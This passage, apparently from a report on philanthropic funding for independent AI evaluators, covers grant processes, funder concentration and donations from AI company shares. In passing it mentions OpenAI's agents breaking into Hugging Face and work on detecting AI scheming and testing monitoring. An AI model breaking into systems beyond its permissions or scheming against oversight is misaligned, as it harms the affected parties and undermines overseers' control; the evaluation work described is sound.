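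The overall success rate can be misleading because it mostly reflects how many people applied. The Alignment Project, a much larger programme run by AISI, received more than 800 applications for research on making AI systems do what people intend, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Its overall success rate was about 7%, close to grantmaking.ai's 6%, but 59% of its shortlisted proposals received funding, compared with 36% of those that grantmaking.ai's reviewers endorsed. Neither programme was specifically for evaluation.

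The public record on funding for evaluation itself consists mainly of calls for proposals. Coefficient Giving closed a call for tests of AI agents in July 2024 after making $25 million in grants. Its next call, *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*, was for a better science of measurement, better ways of giving outsiders access, and tests that would take world-class experts several days. Coefficient Giving warned that tighter security at developers would make access harder. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, also ran a fund. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes more than $5 million for 11 projects, including one by Apollo Research on detecting scheming by AI agents.

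By November 2026, Manifund's list of open calls included neither of Coefficient Giving's evaluation calls, and the industry fund appeared to be winding down. A new evaluator without contacts among grantmakers may find it harder to apply now than in early 2025, even though there is much more money. Public counts of good evaluation proposals that funders have rejected are hard to find, so the rest of the case depends on what grantmakers say.

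Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its impact, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. In the same post, it says it expects to keep refusing many proposals, "even good ones", to concentrate on its most important bets. These refusals therefore don't necessarily indicate a shortage of money.

An exchange under *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving from May 2026, explains how both can be true. A commenter could not see why a funder with so much money needed more grantmakers, and named five organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that could each use another $10 million. A grantmaker declined to discuss particular groups but gave four reasons why a good organisation might still have a gap:

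- It wants money from other funders, and that money is scarcer than Coefficient Giving's.
- It could do useful work with more money, but less useful than the other work Coefficient Giving could fund.
- Its needs have grown since its last grant, and Coefficient Giving cannot reassess every organisation every few months.
- It is waiting for a grantmaker to have time to look at it.

An organisation waiting for an assessment or reassessment is held up by a shortage of grantmakers' time, and giving Coefficient Giving more money would only lengthen the queue. An organisation that wants other funders needs money from a different source, which matters more to an evaluator than to most charities because its independence is part of what it offers. The remaining reason, that the funder has decided its money will do more good elsewhere or later, is the closest to an ordinary shortage of money. But the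 funder does have the money, and another donor can reasonably disagree with its decision.

Projects can also lose funding through bad administration, even when there is more money than expected. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which makes grants mainly to reduce extreme risks from AI, recommended about $63 million in its main 2026 round after predicting $14 million to $28 million. Manifund quotes the chief executive of the organisation that runs the round as saying that a confused process had left some recommended applications without support.

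The evidence is against a general shortage of money for well-known technical evaluators in late 2026. METR has money, Epoch AI has more than doubled its support from its largest funder, and grant assessors are short of time. The case for a shortage is stronger among new and small groups, which may be unable to hire anyone until their first grant arrives. A donor can test a particular claim by asking the applicant which funders refused and why, then checking whether the people and access the project needs are ready. If reviewers liked the work, the team has agreed to start and no other funder has supported it, money is probably what's missing.

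### Shortages differ by subject

The large evaluators concentrate on dangerous abilities and loss of control. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) studied seven other subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of data labelers and content moderators. They collected 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 sources published afterwards, mostly by outsiders, and scored each subject from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for enough detail to understand the result. They also interviewed ten people from model developers.

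Developers' reports scored 0.77 on average and outside evaluations 2.64. Part of that gap comes from how the researchers found their sources. They searched for outside studies by subject and kept only peer-reviewed papers from that search, so a paper on bias was almost certain to cover bias in detail, while a developer's report scored zero on every subject it left out. The differences between subjects are more informative than the overall gap.

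Outsiders cover bias, sensitive content and unequal performance fairly well, since anyone who can use a model can test for them. Developers also take sensitive content seriously because an offensive answer can damage their reputation. They have less reason to care about bias, which one interviewee from a company called "something we downplay" in the current political climate. This roughly fits the public-good argument. Another grant to study bias would fund more of what outsiders already do well, though it might be worthwhile for a new language or group of people.

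Environmental costs are different, because a rule requiring disclosure would help more than a grant. Developers' average score for reporting these costs fell from about 2 in mid-2022 to about 0.2 in 2025, so companies evidently know how to report them and have largely stopped. Outsiders can't work out the costs without knowing how much computing a developer used and where, and some computing providers won't even disclose the location of a data centre.

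Working conditions appeared in only 8% of developers' reports, and outsiders had published almost nothing on them. Privacy also scored badly. For both subjects, Reuel and colleagues point to a lack of reliable methods, and one interviewee from a nonprofit mentioned a lack of research staff. Donors could pay people to develop the methods, but routine testing would probably still be years away.

The study measures what people reported, so it can't show how much money each topic received. It also leaves out reports by METR, Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute because they deal with other risks. But it shows why a single total for evaluation funding can mislead, since money for METR doesn't fund a researcher who studies how content moderators are treated.

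Whether evaluation is underfunded also depends on where evaluators work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reviews research that found auditing concentrated in well-resourced places, with too few evaluators from poorer countries. It also notes that researchers who probe a model can lose access or face legal threats. A large evaluator in Berkeley can hire a lawyer, but a university group in Nairobi may need a grant for legal help before it needs a grant for computing.

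### Research or advocacy?

Some people close to AI safety funding think donors should stop giving to technical research. *Stop donating to AI safety research*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that research nonprofits have plenty of money while political advocacy has very little. It cites 2025 funding of more than $30 million for the research group FAR.AI and nearly $40 million for the research fellowship MATS. The AI industry spent over $100 million on lobbying the US federal government that year, while the post's example of a leading safety advocacy group spent $310,000.

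American tax law explains part of the gap. Donors can deduct gifts to a 501(c)(3) charity, but the law limits how much it can lobby. A 501(c)(4) organisation can lobby without limit, but gifts to it are not deductible and most private foundations avoid funding it. By the post's calculation, a $1 million gift to a charity costs a donor with an income of $5 million about $659,000 after tax. If the donor gave that $659,000 to a lobbying group instead, the group would have to do about one and a half times as much good per dollar to match the charity.

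The post also compares lobbying budgets, which is another spending ratio. Such ratios are more informative for lobbying than for evaluation, because lobbyists on opposite sides compete for the same politicians' attention. But this one compares a whole industry with a single organisation, and the industry also lobbies on matters unrelated to safety. Elsewhere, the post recommends an advocacy group whose initial funding was $20 million from Anthropic.

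The post also said that only three of Coefficient Giving's 158 AI grants in 2025 were for policy. A commenter named several more, and the writer admitted that searching for the word "policy" had been a poor method. Another commenter argued that the tax categories are a distraction, because charities that campaign on extreme AI risks are short of money too. *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025) similarly calls policy and advocacy "much more neglected than technical research".

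The critics are probably right that advocacy is shorter of money than technical research, since big funders avoid it for legal and reputational reasons that have little to do with its quality. That doesn't settle whether evaluation is shorter of money than advocacy. The critics count evaluators as research nonprofits, but lawmakers need evaluators' findings, and a campaign for mandatory testing needs people who can run the tests.

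Advocacy could also bring evaluators more money than grants do. A law that made developers pay for independent assessments would solve much of the public-good problem, because the cost would no longer fall on volunteers. But, like the Massachusetts bill, it would also sharply increase demand for evaluators, so donors who campaign for it should also pay to train evaluators, starting well before it takes effect.

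## How philanthropic grants are made and won

Grants go through roughly the same stages at every funder. The evaluator applies, the funder screens out applications that have no chance, someone investigates the rest, and someone decides. The funder then checks that the recipient can legally take the money, pays it, reads one or two reports, and eventually considers a renewal. Funders differ in who makes the decision and how long it takes, so an evaluator should choose carefully which to approach first.

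### From application to renewal

Some application forms are now very short. On the shared platform Lightcone Commons, applicants describe what they are working on, what they would do with the money, who is involved, and some practical details. An evaluator should answer the question about money in steps. For example, the first $500,000 might pay for one experienced researcher for a year, the next $500,000 for a second, and another $600,000 for computing. Reviewers on this platform and at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) have to judge how much good each additional dollar would do, which is hard to do from a single total. The applicant should also say which developer has agreed to give it access, because the funder can't buy that access.

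A team that is not yet a charity needs an existing charity to receive grants on its behalf, an arrangement known as fiscal sponsorship. The Survival and Flourishing Fund does not recommend grants to individual researchers without a sponsor. AI Lab Watch, which tracks developers' safety practices, received its 2025 grant through the charity Lightcone Infrastructure.

A round of SFF grants takes six to eight months. Applications for its main 2026 round closed on 22 April, it planned to announce recommendations in September, and it pays only after the announcement. SFF also makes smaller early payments called "speculation grants", which most recipients get within a month of approval. An applicant normally needs one to be sure of a place in the round. A grantee that wants more money the following year has to apply again, probably to different reviewers.

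Renewal is easier when the same staff follow a grantee for years. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, says its grantmakers encourage some grantees to come back with larger plans, including bigger computing budgets and higher salaries.

### Staff grantmakers and calls for proposals

Coefficient Giving's employees find most of their projects themselves. One employee investigates each project, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one other person. Decisions can be very quick. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that six weeks passed between the first conversation and a confirmed grant. Twelve days after first talking to the founder Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for his institute, which will draw top mathematicians into AI safety. Tsimerman has a Fields Medal and Resolution's leader, Geoffrey Irving, is an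 established researcher, so an unknown founder may well wait longer.

A funder that wants proposals from people it doesn't know can publish a call. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offered about $10 million for work on what countries other than the United States and China can do about AI, which could include supplying independent evaluators. Most grants were to be between $100,000 and $2 million. The application form took less than an hour to complete, and the foundation expected to reply within four weeks and decide within eight. The call closed on 23 October 2026.

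Staff-led grantmaking suits an evaluator that needs millions of dollars over several years, because a funder will rarely commit that much until one of its staff knows the team well. For the same reason, it suits newcomers poorly unless there is an open call on the right subject. It also makes funding depend heavily on one grantmaker's opinion and availability.

### The S-process

SFF's method, the S-process, can fund applicants even when its reviewers disagree. In 2025, twelve reviewers, called "recommenders", advised one donor, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Each recommender estimates how valuable the first dollar to each applicant would be and how fast that value falls as the applicant gets more. Tallinn rates the recommenders in the same way. Software then distributes the money in small slices. Each slice goes to the recommender Tallinn values most at that point, and then to the applicant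 that recommender values most.

Suppose a donor has $600,000 for three evaluators and trusts two recommenders, Ana and Ben, equally. Ana and Ben take turns giving away $100,000 at a time, and the table shows how each rates the value of another $100,000, out of ten.

| | First $100,000 | Second $100,000 | Third $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana on the biology tester | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Ana on the agent tester | 9 | 7 | 5 |
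| Ana on the newcomer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben on the biology tester | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Ben on the agent tester | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Ben on the newcomer | 9 | 8 | 6 |

Ana goes first and funds the biology tester, and Ben funds the newcomer. On her second turn Ana funds the agent tester, because she rates a first payment to it at 9 and a second payment to the biology tester at 8. Ben then funds the newcomer again, and Ana funds the biology tester again. Ben gives the last $100,000 to the newcomer, because he rates a third payment to it at 6 and a second payment to the agent tester at 5. The newcomer ends up with $300,000, the biology tester with $200,000 and the agent tester with $100,000.

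If the donor had averaged the two sets of scores, the newcomer would have received $100,000 and the biology tester $300,000. The S-process therefore suits an unusual evaluator that one well-informed person loves and others don't understand. It will also sometimes fund a bad project that one recommender has overrated.

The real process softens this by adding a simulated recommender that averages everyone's scores. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for FAR.AI came from that average, presumably because many recommenders liked FAR.AI but few put it at the top. All $754,000 for SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, came from recommenders on the main panel.

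The weak point of the process is how little time recommenders have. Mowshowitz, a recommender four times, reported in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that the latest round had more than 200 applications even after an initial filter. SFF expects a recommender to spend about 30 hours on a round, or about nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz regularly spends longer, sometimes several times as long, and still feels short of time. Applicants should assume that most recommenders will read only one page, and should name the test, the people and the access on that page.

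### Regranting through individuals

Regranting is simpler because Manifund gives trusted people a budget and each can decide on grants alone, often within days. For instance, the researcher Joel Becker gave $150,000 through Manifund to Lyptus Research, an early-stage AI safety group in Sydney. The grant was "bridge funding", meant to keep a group going until larger grants arrive, and he posted his reasons publicly.

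That amount would pay METR's lowest-paid technical employee for about five months, including benefits. Most regrants are much smaller, and Manifund's 234 grants in 2025 averaged about $26,000. Regranting works well for funding a pilot test or covering a gap of a few months between larger grants, but it can't support a team inside a developer. It also favours people who already know a regrantor. Regrantors publish their reasons, so others can spot a poor choice, though usually after the grant has been paid.

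### Shared platforms

Donors who agree on a project can still fail to fund it, because each hopes another will pay so they can spend their own money on something else. Lightcone Commons tries to fix this by having donors who want to fund the same project share its cost in proportion to their total budgets for the round (Habryka, 2026).

For example, one donor has $3 million and is willing to bring an evaluator's total funding up to $100,000, while another has $1 million and would bring it up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 three to one, so the larger donor pays $75,000 and the smaller one $25,000. The smaller donor then pays the remaining $50,000 alone. Each donor pays $75,000 in total, and the evaluator receives $150,000 from a single application.

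The platform keeps most of the S-process but plans a round every three months. Applicants should hear back about two months after a deadline and receive the money within another month. Reviewers don't have to read every application, so someone who understands evaluation can review only evaluators. Invited individuals can also make small grants immediately, and the next round repays them if it funds the same project.

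Donors normally pay a fee of 5% of their donation, including 2% for the reviewers whose advice they follow. The reviewers' share should attract better reviewers, but a reviewer who persuades donors to allocate $10 million using their list earns up to $200,000 whether or not the grants turn out well. Donors can also withdraw until the round is final, so an evaluator shouldn't hire based on a provisional allocation.

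A shared platform is a good place to start for a small evaluator that wants more than one donor. Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million across all kinds of projects, so a large evaluator would still need other funders.

### Comparing the terms

The terms of a grant can matter as much as its size. A general support grant is unrestricted, so the recipient may spend it on anything within its mission. Other grants fund one project, depend on a condition, or are paid only if another donor also gives. The five recipients below were funded on very different terms, and only some of them are evaluators. FAR.AI's figure comes from its announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

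| Recipient | Main work | Money | Terms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Evaluation | $548,000 from SFF's 2025 round | $120,000 as a speculation grant; up to $428,000 to match other donations | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| Epoch AI | Tests models and tracks AI progress | $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving, October 2026 | General support | Epoch AI |
| Redwood Research | Safety research, with some evaluation | More than $70 million recommended by Coefficient Giving's staff | Two years | Coefficient Giving |
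| Resolution | Research on aligning AI with human intentions | $160 million from Coefficient Giving | $108 million base; $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs | Resolution |
| FAR.AI | Safety research, events and training | Over $30 million committed in 2025 | Several funders | *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* |

The biggest grant in the table is for research, so it doesn't belong in a total for evaluation funding. Redwood is harder to classify because most of its work is on new safety methods, but its chief scientist helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and a colleague helped METR test OpenAI's monitoring. FAR.AI is also mainly a research group, although it plans a team to develop ways of checking developers' safety claims.

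General support is the most useful funding for an evaluator because nobody knows months ahead which models will need testing. Epoch AI's $22.7 million in general support is almost exactly a third of the $68 million that Coefficient Giving plans to give it over three years, so it is probably the first of three instalments. Epoch AI also has restricted grants from Coefficient Giving, including $2.7 million for tracking data centres and $600,000 for computing. If Anthropic offered its best researcher a job, Epoch AI could use general support, but not the computing grant, to make a counter-offer.

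Resolution's conditional $52 million protects the funder from paying for staff and computing that the organisation turns out not to need. An evaluator with ambitious hiring plans could reasonably accept the same terms, since the promised money would be available when it found good candidates. It should get the conditions in writing, such as the number of researchers hired by a certain date, and never accept one that depends on what its evaluations find.

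Under METR's matching pledge, Tallinn would add a dollar for each dollar METR raised elsewhere before 30 September 2026, up to $428,000. METR had $71 million in new commitments by August, so it should have easily qualified for the full match if its donors paid in time. FAR.AI chose a lower rate of 25 cents per dollar, so it needs almost $2.9 million from others to claim its full $719,000 from Tallinn.

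Applicants choose these rates because the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) software gives extra weight to projects that ask for matching. Matching is meant to attract outside money, but under SFF's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*, donations count even if the donor had already promised them or had never heard of the match, so some pledges will attract no new money. The pledges are also not legally binding, so an evaluator should budget for the match only after the outside donations have arrived.

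### Funders from outside the field

Most of the funders above became interested in AI because they worried about human extinction or similar catastrophes. An evaluator whose donors all share that outlook will find it harder to answer Bak-Coleman's criticism of the field's ties to effective altruism. METR can cite support from the Pew Charitable Trusts, a large American foundation better known for its public policy work. Its other supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt.

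Schmidt Sciences gave about $10 million to AI safety in 2025 through 27 grants, mostly to academics. The average grant of $370,000 would support a university team developing better tests, but would not cover one METR researcher for a year. Schmidt Sciences also supports FAR.AI and funded a pilot of Epoch AI's test of unsolved mathematical problems.

In a 2026 press release, Humanity AI, a coalition of ten philanthropies, announced $10 million in grants for American nonprofits in education, in labour and the economy, and in the humanities, arts and culture. In its *Open Call for Proposals* (2026), the coalition seeks work led by the affected communities. A team that tests whether a model can help make a weapon has little chance of a grant. Content moderators documenting their own working conditions would have a good chance, and Reuel and colleagues found almost no published evaluations of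 that subject. Among projects that use AI models, Humanity AI gives priority to those using models that anyone can download, which also disadvantages groups that mostly test the big developers' closed systems.

The AI developers Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI paid into the AI Safety Fund alongside philanthropies including the Packard Foundation, and the Frontier Model Forum came to manage it. The fund supported Apollo Research and FAR.AI. Grants in the round that supported Apollo averaged nearly $500,000, enough to pay for a useful study but not a lasting team. The fund now appears to be winding down.

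A fund like this gives grantees some independence from the developers whose money it distributes, though not much if the developers' industry body runs it. The Alignment Project offers more independence because AISI, a government body, runs it. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced $7.5 million for the project, and AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the total from all partners at £27 million, about $35 million. The project funds research, but the same arrangement could fund evaluators. Any evaluator with a rule against taking money from AI companies, as METR has, should decide in advance whether the rule covers money that passes through a fund.

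### Depending on one funder

Coefficient Giving provided about 96% of the money in Epoch AI's public list of grants ($47.8 million of the $50.1 million with listed amounts). The list omits small donations and Epoch AI's contract fees, so Coefficient Giving's share of its total income is lower. Resolution has only one funder so far. Redwood is in much the same position, running on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026).

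Relying on one generous funder saves the director months of fundraising but leaves the team exposed if that funder changes its priorities. The six-person team budgeted earlier would spend about $5.3 million a year before adding to its reserve. If one funder covered 80% of that and then left, a reserve of six months' spending would fill the gap for seven and a half months. If the team had four equal funders and lost one, the same reserve would last two years.

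It is a warning sign if losing one funder would force the evaluator to lay off staff within a year. A director can check this by deleting each funder in turn from a spreadsheet.

Having more supporters doesn't necessarily make an evaluator less dependent on a few donors. FAR.AI names five principal supporters, but SFF's recommendation was at most about 3% of the total. Funders can also share a donor. Tallinn pays for SFF's grants, and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder, is a main donor to Coefficient Giving. Both are among the largest donors on Lightcone Commons, so an evaluator with money from all three funders could still depend largely on two people.

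Those fortunes could shrink together. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that both men's wealth depends heavily on AI and asks how likely the leading developers are to lose around 80% of their value within two years. One respondent got an estimate of 10% from Claude but would have guessed higher. Money from AI company shares would be exposed to the same fall, so an evaluator should want at least one funder whose wealth comes from elsewhere.

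A matching pledge from SFF can help an evaluator depend less on one large donor, because applicants can exclude that donor from the match and must then find new donors to claim the money. Longview, which advises large donors, also runs the Emerging Challenges Fund, which has more than 2,000 individual donors. The fund favours organisations that need to show independence from big funders and from industry, so an evaluator is an obvious candidate. These sources are small, and a large evaluator may still get most of its income from one funder for years. If so, it should keep a bigger reserve and agree on at least a year's notice before the funding ends.

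### Grants too short to hire on

Suppose an evaluator gets a one-year grant for a senior researcher and takes four months to hire one, leaving eight months of salary. If the next funder needs six months to decide, the evaluator must apply for more funding when the researcher has been there for only two months and has published nothing. A good candidate will realize this during the interview, and an AI developer can offer her a permanent job.

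One sign that a grant is too short is a job offer that lasts longer than its funding, or a candidate who turns down the job because of the end date. Grantees can address this by asking for two or three years of funding from the start and beginning to discuss renewal while at least a year remains. Funders can offset the extra risk of a longer grant by making the later years depend on hiring, as Coefficient Giving did with part of Resolution's grant.

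Longer grants seem to be getting easier to obtain, at least for well-known groups. Coefficient Giving made its main grants to Epoch AI about a year apart from 2023 to 2025, then made a three-year commitment in 2026. A funder that still insists on one-year grants may agree to cover a final six months of salaries if it decides not to renew.

### Slow decisions

Lightcone Commons, which has an interest in making its competitors look slow, says the average wait for a charitable grant is more than six months. SFF's timetable is no faster. Such delays hurt evaluators more than most charities, because developers decide when access begins. Apollo Research's assessment at OpenAI lasts four months. If an evaluator received a similar offer and applied to SFF's main round the same day, the assessment would end before SFF announced its decision.

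A funder's decision comes too late if it falls after the developer's start date or after the evaluator can no longer pay salaries. Evaluators should ask for the decision date before writing a long application, and assume "soon" means several months. The quickest sources for a small sum are a speculation grant, a Manifund regrantor, or a direct grant through Lightcone Commons, which hopes to answer most successful applicants within two weeks in later rounds. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund specialises in urgent gaps.

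None of these is likely to pay for a whole embedded team. It would be better for a funder to approve a sum in advance for assessments that nobody can yet schedule, and release it when a developer signs an access agreement. A grantmaker who spends 12 days on a proposal will miss things that six months might have revealed, but for a first grant of a few hundred thousand dollars the speed is usually worth it. The funder can take longer over the renewal, when there are some evaluations to read.

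## How to spend the new donations from AI company shares

A handful of rich donors have so far supplied most of the philanthropic money for evaluators. That could change, because Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026 and many of its employees want to give away some of their new wealth. But most of them can't sell much of their stock yet, and only a small part of what they donate is likely to go to evaluation.

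### From share to grant

Young technology companies pay their staff partly in stock options, which let them buy shares later at a fixed price, or in restricted stock units, which turn into shares once someone has worked there long enough. When the company goes public, a "lock-up" agreement usually stops insiders from selling for some months so they don't all sell at once.

Anthropic is lifting the lock-up on insiders' shares in stages. Directors and officers other than the founders, along with current and former staff, could at first sell up to 316 million shares, capped at 10% of the group's locked-up holdings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that up to 1.3 billion more shares become available for sale in four steps between 15 December and 2 February,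 and another 1.7 billion just after Anthropic publishes its results for 2026. Many staff can neither sell nor donate most of their shares until spring, as Pollard reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026).

The cap also allows a rough estimate of what these people own. If 316 million shares are a tenth of their holdings, the group has about 3.2 billion shares and rights to shares. Those would be worth about $260 billion at the $83 offer price, before tax and the cost of exercising options.

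Once the lock-up ends, an employee can usually give more by donating shares than by selling them and donating the cash. Suppose she has 10,000 shares that cost her $10 each and are now worth $90 each. If she sells them, she pays $280,000 in tax on her $800,000 profit, assuming a 35% rate, and has $620,000 left to donate. If she gives the shares to a charity, it can sell them without paying that tax and keep the full $900,000.

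The shares often go first to a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that holds a gift until the donor recommends where to send it. The donor gets her tax deduction immediately and can't take the money back, but American law sets no deadline for passing it on. Anthropic works with several providers of these accounts, including Daffy.

Anthropic also matches employees' gifts. Olson (2026) reported in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that early hires could get a three-to-one match, and that the company says about half its staff take part in matching. A three-to-one match would turn the gift of 10,000 shares into 40,000, worth $3.6 million. The company pays the match in its own Class N shares, so the charity still has to sell them. The Information's *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* describes the cost as a non-cash expense, which other shareholders bear by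 owning a smaller part of the company.

Turning donations into evaluation work takes time. Suppose an employee can donate from March 2027 and spends two months choosing a funder to pass the money to. If the funder takes six months to make a grant and the evaluator takes four months to hire someone, the new evaluator starts work in March 2028, about 16 months after the listing. Very large gifts can take much longer. Fortune's *American giving hit $617 billion in 2025* (2026) describes a $3.1 billion bequest that the estate of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen paid seven years after his death.

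### Pledged, committed and paid

Headlines tend to add together money at very different stages. The share values for Anthropic below use the offer price.

| Source | Amount | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's seven founders | 80% of their shares, or $112 billion | Pledged |
| Anthropic's staff, with the company match | Perhaps 5% of the company, or $56 billion | Part pledged, part already in donor-advised funds |
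| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of the company, or $56 billion | Planned; needs shareholders' approval |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | 26% of OpenAI, or about $130 billion | The foundation owns it but has to sell shares to spend it |
| OpenAI Foundation's main programme | $25 billion | Promised for health and AI resilience |
| OpenAI Foundation's first resilience grants | A little over $130 million | Close to final in June; no published list by November |

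The founders' pledge is the largest new promise in the table, but they have not handed over the shares. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". The founders may also want to fund causes other than AI safety. The US Treasury secretary has said that at least one of them will soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children.

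The 5% for staff is an inference. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that earlier pledges and the new fund together cover roughly 20% of its shares. The founders account for about 10% and the fund for 5%, which leaves about 5% for everyone else. Evaluators will probably receive this money first, because thousands of people can each decide to give some of it. METR, however, can't accept donations from employees of the leading AI companies.

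Evaluators should not budget for any money from the Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) describes the fund as a company that Anthropic would wholly own. The board could add another 2% of shares for every 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a baseline. The main example given for using the money is helping workers harmed by AI, and most of Anthropic's own safety research would stay outside the fund. Anthropic has not disclosed who would run the fund or who would receive its money. Gamboa (2026) reported in *Anthropic expands AI support for nonprofits as it files to sell shares* that critics see pledges like this as a bid for public goodwill. An evaluator that refuses developers' money would have to refuse the fund's money too, even if the fund turns out to be generous.

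In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, announced a $25 billion commitment that covers "AI resilience", meaning technical protection against harm from AI, which is broader than evaluation. No charity can enforce a general promise like this. The foundation's first resilience grants, which total about 0.1% of the value of its stake in OpenAI, are a much better guide than the $25 billion figure to what evaluators might receive soon.

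### How much of $40 billion a year would reach evaluation

Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Stan points out that this is a modelled projection and depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. Anthropic has now done so. In May, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe had estimated at least $37 billion a year. The two figures are probably not independent, since any such estimate depends on the value of the same few companies.

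For comparison, Americans gave $617 billion to charity in 2025, so $40 billion would increase that by about 6.5%. The share that would go to evaluation is much harder to predict. The table multiplies three assumptions.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added giving per year | $20 billion | $40 billion | $40 billion |
| Share for AI safety | 1% | 5% | 15% |
| Share of that for evaluation | 5% | 5% | 10% |
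| **Evaluation per year** | **$10 million** | **$100 million** | **$600 million** |

In the middle case, evaluation gets one dollar in every 400. The 5% share for evaluation is based on current giving. METR's $71 million and Epoch AI's $23 million a year from Coefficient Giving are about 5% of what AI safety donors expect to give in 2026. The share for AI safety is closer to a guess. AI company staff also care about global poverty and animal welfare, and charities in those fields are already preparing to ask them for money. Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell, which funds global health charities, to $1 billion in July.

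The low case would pay for one or two six-person teams. The middle case would pay for two organisations, each large enough to cover five developers. The high case would pay for more than 14 such organisations, which the field could not staff for years. An evaluator should therefore be able to survive on the low-case funding, and a large funder should have a plan for the high case.

### Give now or wait?

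The blogger Jeff Kaufman has made the best-known case for giving early. Many Anthropic employees share his priorities and may soon have a lot to donate. Once they start, they will fund the best projects, leaving less valuable ones for other donors. Donors with similar priorities should therefore consider giving more now, even out of savings.

Suppose the best unfunded evaluation project today does 10 units of good per dollar, and by 2028 the best one left does only 4. A donor who waits until 2028 and earns 10% on her money can do 4.4 units of good for each dollar she has today. Waiting would be better only if she could earn more than 150% over that time.

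Early money can also make later money more useful. GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, has spent months looking for obstacles to growing quickly. It raised investment this year to build a supply chain for many more phones. An evaluator could similarly hire a recruiter and two or three research managers before the large donations arrive.

Donors also have good reasons to wait. METR has said it can raise the money it needs, so another dollar may already do less good at the best-known evaluators. Donors will also know more soon. Transluce's assessment at OpenAI should end in January and Apollo Research's in the first half of 2027, and their reports will show what embedded evaluators can find. If AI share prices collapse, the new donors may never arrive, and a donor who kept some money back could rescue good teams that others had abandoned.

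Kaufman's argument is convincing for small and new evaluators, which need money now for a first hire or a pilot test. It is much weaker for an organisation with a year's spending in the bank. A donor whose wealth doesn't depend on AI could sensibly give most of this year's budget to small groups now and keep the rest in case of a crash.

People who own AI company shares can sell them early and choose recipients later. An Anthropic employee, for example, can move shares into a donor-advised fund as soon as the lock-up allows, ask the fund to sell them, and take two years to decide where the money goes. Holding the shares for those two years instead is a bet on one company. The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* reports that shares in Cerebras, which makes AI chips, fell sharply in the six months after its listing, and that employees who had held on to them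 lost out.

### Why the money is hard to spend

Kumar Garg runs Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit that matches funders with scientific projects. He told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". Coefficient Giving has also been saying that it has too few grantmakers, and some arithmetic shows how that shortage would grow.

The middle case above would add $2 billion a year for AI safety as a whole. Coefficient Giving's average AI grant in 2025 was roughly $2.6 million, so the new money would fund about 770 grants of that size a year. If one grantmaker can investigate and manage 25 grants a year, the field would need about 30 more grantmakers. If the grants averaged $26,000, as Manifund's did in 2025, it would need more than 3,000 more grantmakers. The workload depends on the number of grants, because a small grant often takes nearly as long to check as a large one.

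Thirty people who can tell a good evaluation proposal from a bad one will be hard to find, because they need much of the same knowledge as experienced evaluators, who are already scarce.

Evaluators can also grow only so fast. If METR grew from 35 staff by 50% a year, which would be quick, it would have about 118 after three years. At about $700,000 per person, as in the earlier budget, it would then spend about $83 million a year. Donors promised METR most of that sum in six months of 2026, so they could easily give faster than it can hire. If they compete to expand the same few teams, some of the extra money will go into higher salaries for the same work.

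New donors also tend to rely on intermediaries. *Gilded Giving 2026* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2026) criticises the biggest donors for preferring to give through intermediaries rather than directly to charities. Using intermediaries makes sense for an engineer whose job leaves her no time to assess evaluators. But her money might go from a donor-advised fund to a pooled fund, then to a regrantor and then to a team, with a wait at each stage. If she already knows that a team is good, she should give to it directly.

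### Ways to spend it faster

The obvious remedy is to train more grantmakers, for example through a fellowship. Suppose ten people each spend six months working under experienced grantmakers, at a total cost of $2 million. If four of them go on to manage $20 million a year each, the programme will have cost 2.5% of the money they manage in their first year.

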